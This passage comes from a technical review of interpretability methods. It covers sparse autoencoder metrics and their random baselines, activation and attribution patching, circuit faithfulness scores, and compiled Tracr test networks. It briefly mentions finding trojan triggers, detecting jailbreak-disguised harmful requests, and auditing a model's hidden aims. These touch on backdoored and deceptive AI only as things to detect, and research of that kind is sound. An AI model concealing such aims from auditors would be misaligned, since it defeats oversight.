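This is unsurprising given the squared error. With these frequencies, the most common 7% of features account for half of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rest. A feature that is active once in 300,000 tokens hardly changes the average error, but an investigator may still need it, for example if it responds to the trigger of a trojan.

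How well an SAE recovers the true features depends heavily on its design and training settings. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data with correlated features and hierarchies, such as "terrier" under "dog". It pairs learned directions one-to-one with true ones and averages their cosine similarities. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these data. They scored between 0.56 and 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 on a similar measure, with TopK again the best. SAEs can therefore learn many directions approximately, but good reconstruction does not show that they have.

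### SAEs with random parts

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first froze the decoder directions at random values and trained only the other parameters. The second trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The third froze the encoder directions, which largely determine when each latent fires.

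The detection test measured interpretability, using equal numbers of passages that did and did not activate the latent. Probing measured how well the best latent separates texts by a known property, such as an author's profession. The causal editing test transferred latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language.

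The best handicapped version came close to the trained SAE on each test. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single version achieved both of the last two scores, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| Score | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
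| Probing, best latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, best five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The version with the best editing score can learn a good deal about the network's features, even though its directions start out random. Because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. This version's editing score therefore does not show that random directions are enough. The fully frozen decoder is the stricter control, and it did clearly worse at editing.

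Training also helped somewhat overall. Across two models and three seeds (different random starting weights), fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the margins are small compared with the scores. A dictionary of random directions scores 0.69 on probing, so a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that training found a latent for the concept. With 73,728 latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a rejection of SAEs, and recommend reporting the gap to these baselines for every metric.

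### SAEs on random networks

Another control removes what the language model learned instead of altering the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. They then had a judge model use each latent's description to identify which highlighted tokens had actually activated it.

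The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the random networks scored lower for the smallest ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that a word like "dog" had no consistent representation.

That control suggests why random networks do well. If "dog" always starts from the same vector, its activations can remain distinctive after passing through random layers. An SAE can then learn a latent for the token "dog", and the description "the word dog" will be correct. Such a latent provides information about the text but none about what the network learned.

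Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $k$. A latent that fires only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on "dog", "spaniel", "leash" and "barked" has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features, but tended to stay low in the random networks. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not enough to show that a latent reflects learning. It is more likely to do so if a description also predicts where it fires.

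### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features (cited in Chanin). The overlap should be much higher if SAEs simply uncovered a fixed list of features.

The other 70% may still be meaningful, because a network may have far more features than the dictionary has room for, and each run may find a different selection. Absorption may also differ between runs, with one SAE merging "dog" into "terrier" and another merging it into "spaniel". But a researcher claiming that a latent is one of the model's own units should check that a second SAE finds it. The absence of a latent for a feature is even weaker evidence about the model, since another seed might have produced one.

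### What each score certifies

Chanin examined whether the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. A useful metric's score should be stable for the same SAE, improve during training and agree with the true answer on artificial data.

Two of the metrics failed badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting latents damages one classifier without damaging related ones. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on. Even at SCR's usual setting of 10 deleted latents, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

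Probing was more reliable, particularly in a version that used 113 datasets instead of the original 5. On artificial data, scores from the original version agreed fairly well with the true answer, but they approached the maximum too early. When the probe could use 16 latents, almost all SAEs whose similarity to the true features was between 0.56 and 0.79 had accuracies above 0.99. When the probe uses one latent, the original version can only separate two SAEs in a single run if their scores differ by about 0.035, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the frozen-decoder comparison.

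| Metric | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The latents preserve most of the activation vector | Whether the directions are the network's features |
| Loss recovered (the model's performance when reconstructions replace its activations) | The reconstruction keeps most of what the model needs | Whether single latents mean anything |
| Interpretability | A description predicts where a latent fires | Whether the network learned the feature, or uses it |
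| Probing with a few latents | Some latents track a known concept | Whether a random dictionary would do as well |
| Causal editing | Changing a set of latents changes one fact and spares others | Whether those latents are the model's own units |
| Agreement across seeds | The latent does not depend on one training run | Whether it reflects the model or only the text |
| Recovery on artificial data | The design can find features under the stated assumptions | Whether real activations meet those assumptions |
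| SCR and TPP | Little, given their failures | Almost everything |

Compared against frozen and random-network baselines, these scores can show that a particular SAE learned something beyond what chance and the text provide, but none of them proves that it found the features the network uses.

### Against a simple probe

Smith and colleagues ran a more practical test, which was whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a Gemma chat model. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The data also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. They held back some of the jailbreaks and some of the harmful-looking prompts for a final test on unfamiliar data.

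They expected SAEs to do well there, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, a linear probe on the whole activation vector did better, and was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar data. A classifier using the best single latent could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

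Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks and reported that adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance, even with scarce data or noisy labels. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that work, says that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Peng and colleagues summarise a study of 500 concepts in which prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at steering a model towards a chosen concept. DeepMind's team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

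Sam Marks, a co-author of earlier work on circuits made of SAE latents, objected that these probing experiments are not a fair test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help, because classifiers restricted to a few concepts don't necessarily generalise better than others. He thinks a fairer test would let people use the latents' meanings, for example by removing latents that represent an irrelevant cue.

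His objection applies to the comparison of sparse and dense classifiers. But Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents, and this probe also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar data than a probe on the original vector. The SAE had therefore lost some of the information that identifies harmful requests. For detecting a concept that one can already name and label, a linear probe is better and needs much less compute.

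### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by pointing out that these failures all involve concepts chosen in advance. A probe can detect dogs only if someone thinks to look for dogs, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts, which researchers can search for any related to an outcome.

In one study, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the latents that predicted how many readers clicked, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and people rated them as more helpful. This is good evidence that SAEs can find patterns in text, but weaker evidence that they help explain networks, because the researchers were studying what attracts readers rather than how a model works.

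Other cases do concern a model's workings. In one cited by Peng and colleagues, researchers used sparse methods closely related to SAEs to study how a language model adds 36 and 59. Some latents represented adding a number near 40 to one near 50, others represented an answer ending in 5, and together they produced 95. Few people would have trained a probe for "roughly 40 plus roughly 50". Auditors have also used SAE latents to look for a model's hidden aims, though searching the model's training data was a strong alternative.

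Even in DeepMind's negative study, the latents helped the team quickly find that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with brackets. The team corrected the data before training its final probes, which slightly favoured the linear probes in the comparison because they could no longer learn the formatting. The researchers think they could have found the problem without an SAE given more time, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar results from simpler methods.

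The flaws above also matter less for discovery, because researchers can test a hypothesis without relying on the latent that suggested it. Suppose a latent for dogs is active whenever a model rejects a rental application. The latent may fail to activate on terriers, and an SAE trained with another seed might not contain it. Researchers can still test whether the model penalises dog owners by writing pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant has a dog and comparing the model's decisions. However, training the SAE was unnecessary if another language model would have suggested the same hypothesis after reading the rejected applications.

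## Changing components to find what they cause

A latent can be active whenever a text mentions dogs and still have no effect on what the model writes. To find out what a component causes, researchers change its activation during a run and measure the effect on the output. Ablation replaces the activation with a neutral value, such as zero. Activation patching replaces it with the same component's activation from a different run.

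### A patching experiment from start to finish

Suppose we want to know which components lead a language model to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use this example to explain the procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt).
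2. Choose a metric, such as the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit.
3. Choose a component, such as the output of one MLP layer.
4. Run the model on both prompts, recording the metric each time and saving the component's activation from the clean run.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one.
6. Record the metric, then repeat the last two steps for other components.

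Researchers usually put the result on a common scale, called normalised recovery:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference $m$ is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run, the recovery is (2.0 + 1.0)/(3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. The patch restored three quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A negative recovery means the patch pushed the model further towards "Paris".

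Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of "Rome", partly because measuring the probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely. If the probability is already close to zero in the corrupted run, patching in such a component's activation can hardly lower it further.

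Patching can only find components that respond differently to the two prompts. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both in English and both have a place as the answer, so components that respond only to those features will seem unimportant. Patching would instead find components that deal with language if the corrupted prompt were an Italian version of the clean one.

Much of the research on patching uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, "Mary". Different corrupted prompts isolate different parts of the task:

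| Names in the prompt, in order | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John (clean) | Mary, the second name | |
| Mary, John, Mary | John, the second name | Which name is the answer |
| Mary, John, John | Mary, the first name | Where the answer is |
| John, Mary, Mary | John, the first name | Both |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | The names, and whether any name repeats |

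### What to put in place of an activation

Zero is the simplest replacement, but it has no special meaning for most components. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.2 on texts about dogs and 4.8 on all others. Setting it to zero changes it by about 5, over ten times the 0.4 difference between the two kinds of text. If the output then changes, the cause may be the loss of the 4.8 present on every text rather than the loss of information about dogs.

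Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset. This keeps what all the inputs have in common and removes what varies between them. The average can still be a value the component never takes. For example, a component that is always 1 or −1 may have an average of 0. Resample ablation avoids this by using the activation from another real input, though that activation may be inconsistent with the other activations in the run.

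Some researchers corrupt the prompt instead, by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar token, such as another name, and got different results. In GPT-2 XL, the noise method located factual recall in a few MLP layers, with a peak two to five times as high as the one from swapping tokens. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different attention heads. With noise, one head seemed to reduce performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps by detecting repeated names. The head normally attends from the second "John" to the first, but this pattern largely disappeared when the researchers added noise.

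Zhang and Nanda present this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the network's normal workings, and they recommend swapping tokens instead. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer pairs of real prompts. Another drawback of noise is that the results depend heavily on its strength. With slightly less noise, the model can sometimes still recover the right answer.

### Removing and restoring can disagree

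The Colosseum experiment is an example of denoising, which restores a clean activation in a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the clean one. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose two heads, A and B, each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later component could give "Rome" a high logit if either head outputs 1 (OR), or only if both do (AND).

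| Change | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, remove A | "Rome" survives, so A seems not to matter | "Rome" is lost, so A seems necessary |
| Clean run, remove B | "Rome" survives, so B seems not to matter | "Rome" is lost, so B seems necessary |
| Corrupted run, restore A | "Rome" returns, so A seems sufficient | No effect, so A seems not to matter |
| Corrupted run, restore B | "Rome" returns, so B seems sufficient | No effect, so B seems not to matter |
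| Clean run, remove both | "Rome" is lost | "Rome" is lost |

Removing heads one at a time would miss both heads in the OR case, and restoring them one at a time would miss both in the AND case. Running both kinds of experiment and testing some heads in pairs helps distinguish the cases.

Real networks contain something close to an OR gate. In GPT-2 small, ablating one of the heads that copy the answer in the IOI task causes backup heads to start copying it instead, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. This drop is still visible, but a researcher using a strict cut-off might discard the head.

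Restoring a single component can give a recovery of 1 even when the behaviour also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the "Prize" logit. Removing either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, but restoring the neuron alone brings it back, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the head's computation.

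### From single heads to a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Ordinary patching gives limited information about these connections because every later component receives the changed activation. Path patching changes only what one chosen later component receives from the patched one. It can show whether head A affects the output only through head B, or affects it directly while B strengthens or weakens A's signal, which ordinary patching can't distinguish. Path patching also avoids triggering self-repair if we change only what a head sends directly to the output, because the backup heads still receive their usual inputs.

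*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used such interventions to explain how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. The circuit it describes has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others, in layers 7 and 8, pass on a signal that reduces later heads' attention to "John". As a result, name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence.

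Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could do the task without the rest of the model (faithfulness), whether it included everything important (completeness), and whether it contained nothing unnecessary (minimality). The results supported the explanation but also showed gaps in it. Zhang and Nanda used a simpler method, patching one head at a time with swapped names, and detected only one of the three main name movers.

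Finding a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the output, ablating each connection (edge) in turn and keeping those that matter to the output. ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand, but each edge needs its own forward pass, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. That paper adds that automated methods don't explain what the selected components mean, so a researcher still has to work out, for example, that a certain head copies names.

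### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching replaces thousands of patched runs with one gradient calculation. It estimates how much the metric $m$ would change if a component's activation $a$ moved from its clean to its corrupted value:

$$\hat{c} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

Apart from its sign, this estimate is the gradient-times-input score used in attribution maps, measured from the corrupted activation instead of from zero. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. Edge attribution patching, the method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), scores every edge this way and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

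The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation, so saturation can make it inaccurate, as it can with gradient maps. If the metric is flat around the clean activation, the estimated effect is zero, even if a real patch would change the output a lot. Averaging the slope over several points, as integrated gradients does, helps but requires more passes.

Some metrics make every estimate zero. One is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It can't be negative and is zero when nothing has been patched, so it is at its minimum for the unpatched model, and all its slopes there are zero.

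Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, relevance patching, treats some quantities that depend on the activations as constants during the backward pass, including the scaling factor in layer normalisation. It takes the same number of passes as attribution patching. They compared both methods with real activation patching on 100 IOI prompts, using correlation:

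| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

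Relevance patching was better in all but one of these comparisons, and for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large it gave a good estimate where the other method's was useless. But it was much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested. It also doesn't fix saturation in general, because a ReLU that is off in the clean run still passes nothing back. On large models, both methods are best used to produce a shortlist for researchers to check with real patches.

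The same methods work on SAE latents. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. However, these circuits also include error terms, which hold whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the 100 latents leave out part of the computation, which passes through terms that nobody has interpreted.

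### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, builds a graph of the steps that lead to a model's output on one prompt. The researchers replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and write to several later ones. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that prompt, as rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day*. This makes the effect of one latent on another linear, so it is easy to calculate. For the earlier prompt about the animal that spins webs, a graph might show "webs" activating a latent for spiders, which then raises the logit for "8".

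Each graph contains error nodes for the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder misses. These nodes can have a large effect on the answer, but they have no description. If researchers leave the errors out, the replacement model often behaves differently from the original. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, even the best replacement model chose the same top token as the original on only 50% of prompts.

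Fixing the attention patterns also hides what determines where each head attends. A graph can show that a head carried information from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John". Selecting the name to attend to is the most important step in the IOI circuit, because the heads in layers 7 and 8 work by changing where the name mover heads attend.

A graph also describes only one prompt, and its links are predictions about the original model. Users can test these predictions with the open-source library *circuit-tracer* by setting a latent to a new value and observing the output. If the spider latent matters, suppressing it should make "8" less likely. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps, which is fair. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, have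 since replicated and extended the method.

### Testing a stated hypothesis

Researchers use the methods so far to search for important components. In causal abstraction, they instead start with a hypothesis about the steps a network takes and test whether interventions have the effects the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is a small program, and the researchers match each of its variables to a part of the network.

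For the IOI task, the program might first check whether the repeated name comes first, then output the name in the other position. Suppose we run the model on "Mary and John … John" and patch in the activation that supposedly holds this variable from "John and Mary … John". If we make the same change to the program's variable, it treats the first name as the repeated one and outputs the second, "John". If the hypothesis is right, the model should also switch from "Mary" to "John". This is an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions in which the model's output matches the program's.

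The variable may not occupy a whole component. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that gives the predicted outputs when patched. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) used DAS to look for the name's position in GPT-2 small. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 scored about 70%. The best direction in any one of that layer's attention heads scored 0%, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%, so the information seems to be spread over many heads.

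An accuracy of 100% means that the program predicts the network's behaviour under every intervention tested, but the program may still be uninteresting. Wu and colleagues give the example of a program whose only variable holds the final answer. Any network that produces the answer will match this program somewhere. DAS can also overfit because it learns its direction from data, so researchers must measure its accuracy on new prompts.

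Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing activations with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. For example, if a head only detects which name is repeated, its activation should be interchangeable with one from any other prompt where the same name is repeated. The researcher makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits at once and checks whether the model still performs the task. If performance drops, the hypothesis is incomplete.

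A vague hypothesis passes easily. One that declares everything relevant, for example, passes because it permits no replacements. The full method also treats each path through the network separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*).

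### The subspace illusion

A direction can pass an interchange test even though the network never uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The input reaches the output only through $h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but always zero. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, we replace only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

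$$h \leftarrow h + \left[(h' - h) \cdot v\right]v$$

Let $x = 1$, and patch from a run with $x' = 5$. Patching $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also changes the output to 5, even though $v$ doesn't involve $h_3$. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit determines the size of the change, and the second passes it on to the output. Neither unit does this in a normal run, so the patch has created a new route instead of finding an existing one.

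Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They patched the layer 8 MLP to flip the name's position, which would lower the logit difference if it worked. Patching the whole activation raised the logit difference by 8% on average, but patching a single direction within that activation, found with DAS, lowered it by 46.7%.

An MLP in this model has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the tested direction that lay in those dimensions reduced its effect to 13.5%. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7% before the same kind of test and 127.5% after it, which suggests that the network uses that direction.

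Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, and that a correct direction can therefore fail the test. They apply the test to $h_3$ in the three-unit network. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output changes $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector, even though the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, so $h_3$ passes the test. But the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes after rescaling, because only one direction affects the output in this tiny network. The example therefore shows that the test can accept bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

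They also object that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would read as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit difference can halve while the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but the logit difference here averaged 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. Halving it leaves odds of about 6 to 1, which is a large shift. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several such components together could change the answer.

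Both groups find that this MLP contributes little or nothing to the name's position in normal runs. Researchers should therefore patch the whole component as well. If a direction has a much larger effect than the component containing it, they need more evidence before claiming that the network uses the direction.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit preserved 87% of the full model's logit difference. To measure this, they ran the model on normal prompts and replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over prompts containing three different names. Miller and colleagues changed details of this procedure that may seem minor and got scores above 100% and below 0%.

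Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores were also lower when ablating at every token position than when ablating only outside the circuit's claimed positions. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. A score that high means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does, so the circuit may be missing components that weaken this preference.

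The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The measured scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even if the circuit and the model behave differently on many prompts.

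Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. All IOI prompts call for a name, so mean ablation preserves the information that the next word should be a name, while zero ablation destroys it. A circuit therefore needs to include the components that compute this information only if it is tested with zero ablation. Both methods are valid, but a score is only meaningful alongside the method that produced it. Comparing scores from different studies can therefore be misleading, and none of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed used exactly the same method as another.

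### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Research since 2025 has shown that the circuit itself can change with the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Any method must score components on individual prompts, average the scores, and apply a cut-off. If two edges have average scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and the cut-off is 0.50, a new sample could easily remove the first edge from the circuit and add the second.

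The study found that the scores vary between prompts even with exact interventions, so better approximations alone won't remove the variation. Exact interventions take so much compute that the study used them only for GPT-2 small on two tasks. It also counted all edges equally, so the circuits may share a stable core of important edges while the minor ones vary.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a new method of scoring edges reduces the variation caused by drawing new prompts from the same source. Rewording the prompts is a harder problem, and the paper found that circuits commonly depend on the sentence template even when the task stays the same. Other researchers have proposed defining circuits for templates rather than tasks, but the paper argues that this dependence reveals a shortcoming in current models and in how researchers define a task. Either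 way, a circuit found with one template supports a claim about only that template until someone tests it on others. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this instability with a method that offers guarantees for when the examples change.

Different circuits for the same behaviour can both be correct. In the OR example, a circuit with head A alone works as well as one with head B alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that several circuits can reproduce a behaviour without error, and that some models run more than one algorithm for a task at once. It also cites a case of stability, in which Gemma 2B's circuit for subject-verb agreement was very similar in English and Spanish.

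Researchers can measure how stable a circuit is by repeating the search with several samples of prompts and several wordings. Edges that appear in nearly every run are the best candidates for exact patching in both directions. If an edge appears in only half the runs, researchers can check whether another edge takes its place in the other half. If so, the two may be alternatives, in which case ablating both should have a much larger effect than ablating either alone.

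## Building test networks whose workings are known

A circuit that stays the same across every sample and wording can still be wrong. Researchers can't check it against the true circuit of a trained language model, because nobody knows what that is. They therefore build networks whose workings they know, run a method on them as if they were unfamiliar, and compare the result with the known workings. XAI-Units provides such tests for attribution scores, and SynthSAEBench provides them for SAEs. Tests for circuits, descriptions and trojans use several kinds of reference answer, some more certain than others.

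### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Select-aggregate operations choose some positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

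1. Draw the program as a graph, with one node per operation.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Translate each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others.
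6. Write out the weight matrices.

One of their programs computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "x a c x", the layers write these values:

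| Layer | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| MLP 1 writes `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 writes `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

At the third position, the attention head averages 1, 0 and 0, which gives 1/3. The two empty layers are there only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers.

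A circuit method should return MLP 1 and attention 2 and reject the other two layers. A probe for the token "a" would be perfectly accurate at every layer because the input dimensions store each token's identity, even though the program never uses the difference between "a" and "c".

### Marking a circuit

Suppose a network has 60 possible edges, of which its program uses 6. A method returns 8 edges, and 5 of them are right. Then

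$$\text{precision} = \frac{5}{8} \approx 0.63, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

and F1 is 0.71. Choosing 8 edges at random would find 0.8 correct ones on average, for a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 0.13, so the method is much better than chance. But a researcher using its circuit would have to explain three connections that play no part in the task, and would miss one that does.

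The scores also depend on the cut-off. With a stricter one, the method might return only 4 edges, all correct, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Benchmarks often avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the AUC, here the chance that a random true edge scores above a random false one. The AUC can overstate accuracy when true edges are rare. Suppose there are 6,000 possible edges, and 60 false ones score above all 6 true ones. The AUC is 0.99, but the smallest circuit that includes all the true edges has 66 edges, 91% of which are wrong.

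### Why compiled networks are too easy

Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own axis. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover programs from such weights. It reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. No comparable method exists for networks that learned from data.

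A method that lists the layers with nonzero weights would therefore get a perfect score in the example above, because it would return exactly MLP 1 and attention 2. The same method would be useless on a trained network, where it would return every layer because hardly any weight is exactly zero.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all the other weights unchanged. The program above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14, and the less important variables were stored in superposition. A compressed program for sorting numbers was also nearly perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The original network used a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed one seemed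 to store the position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar".

### Training a network to follow a circuit

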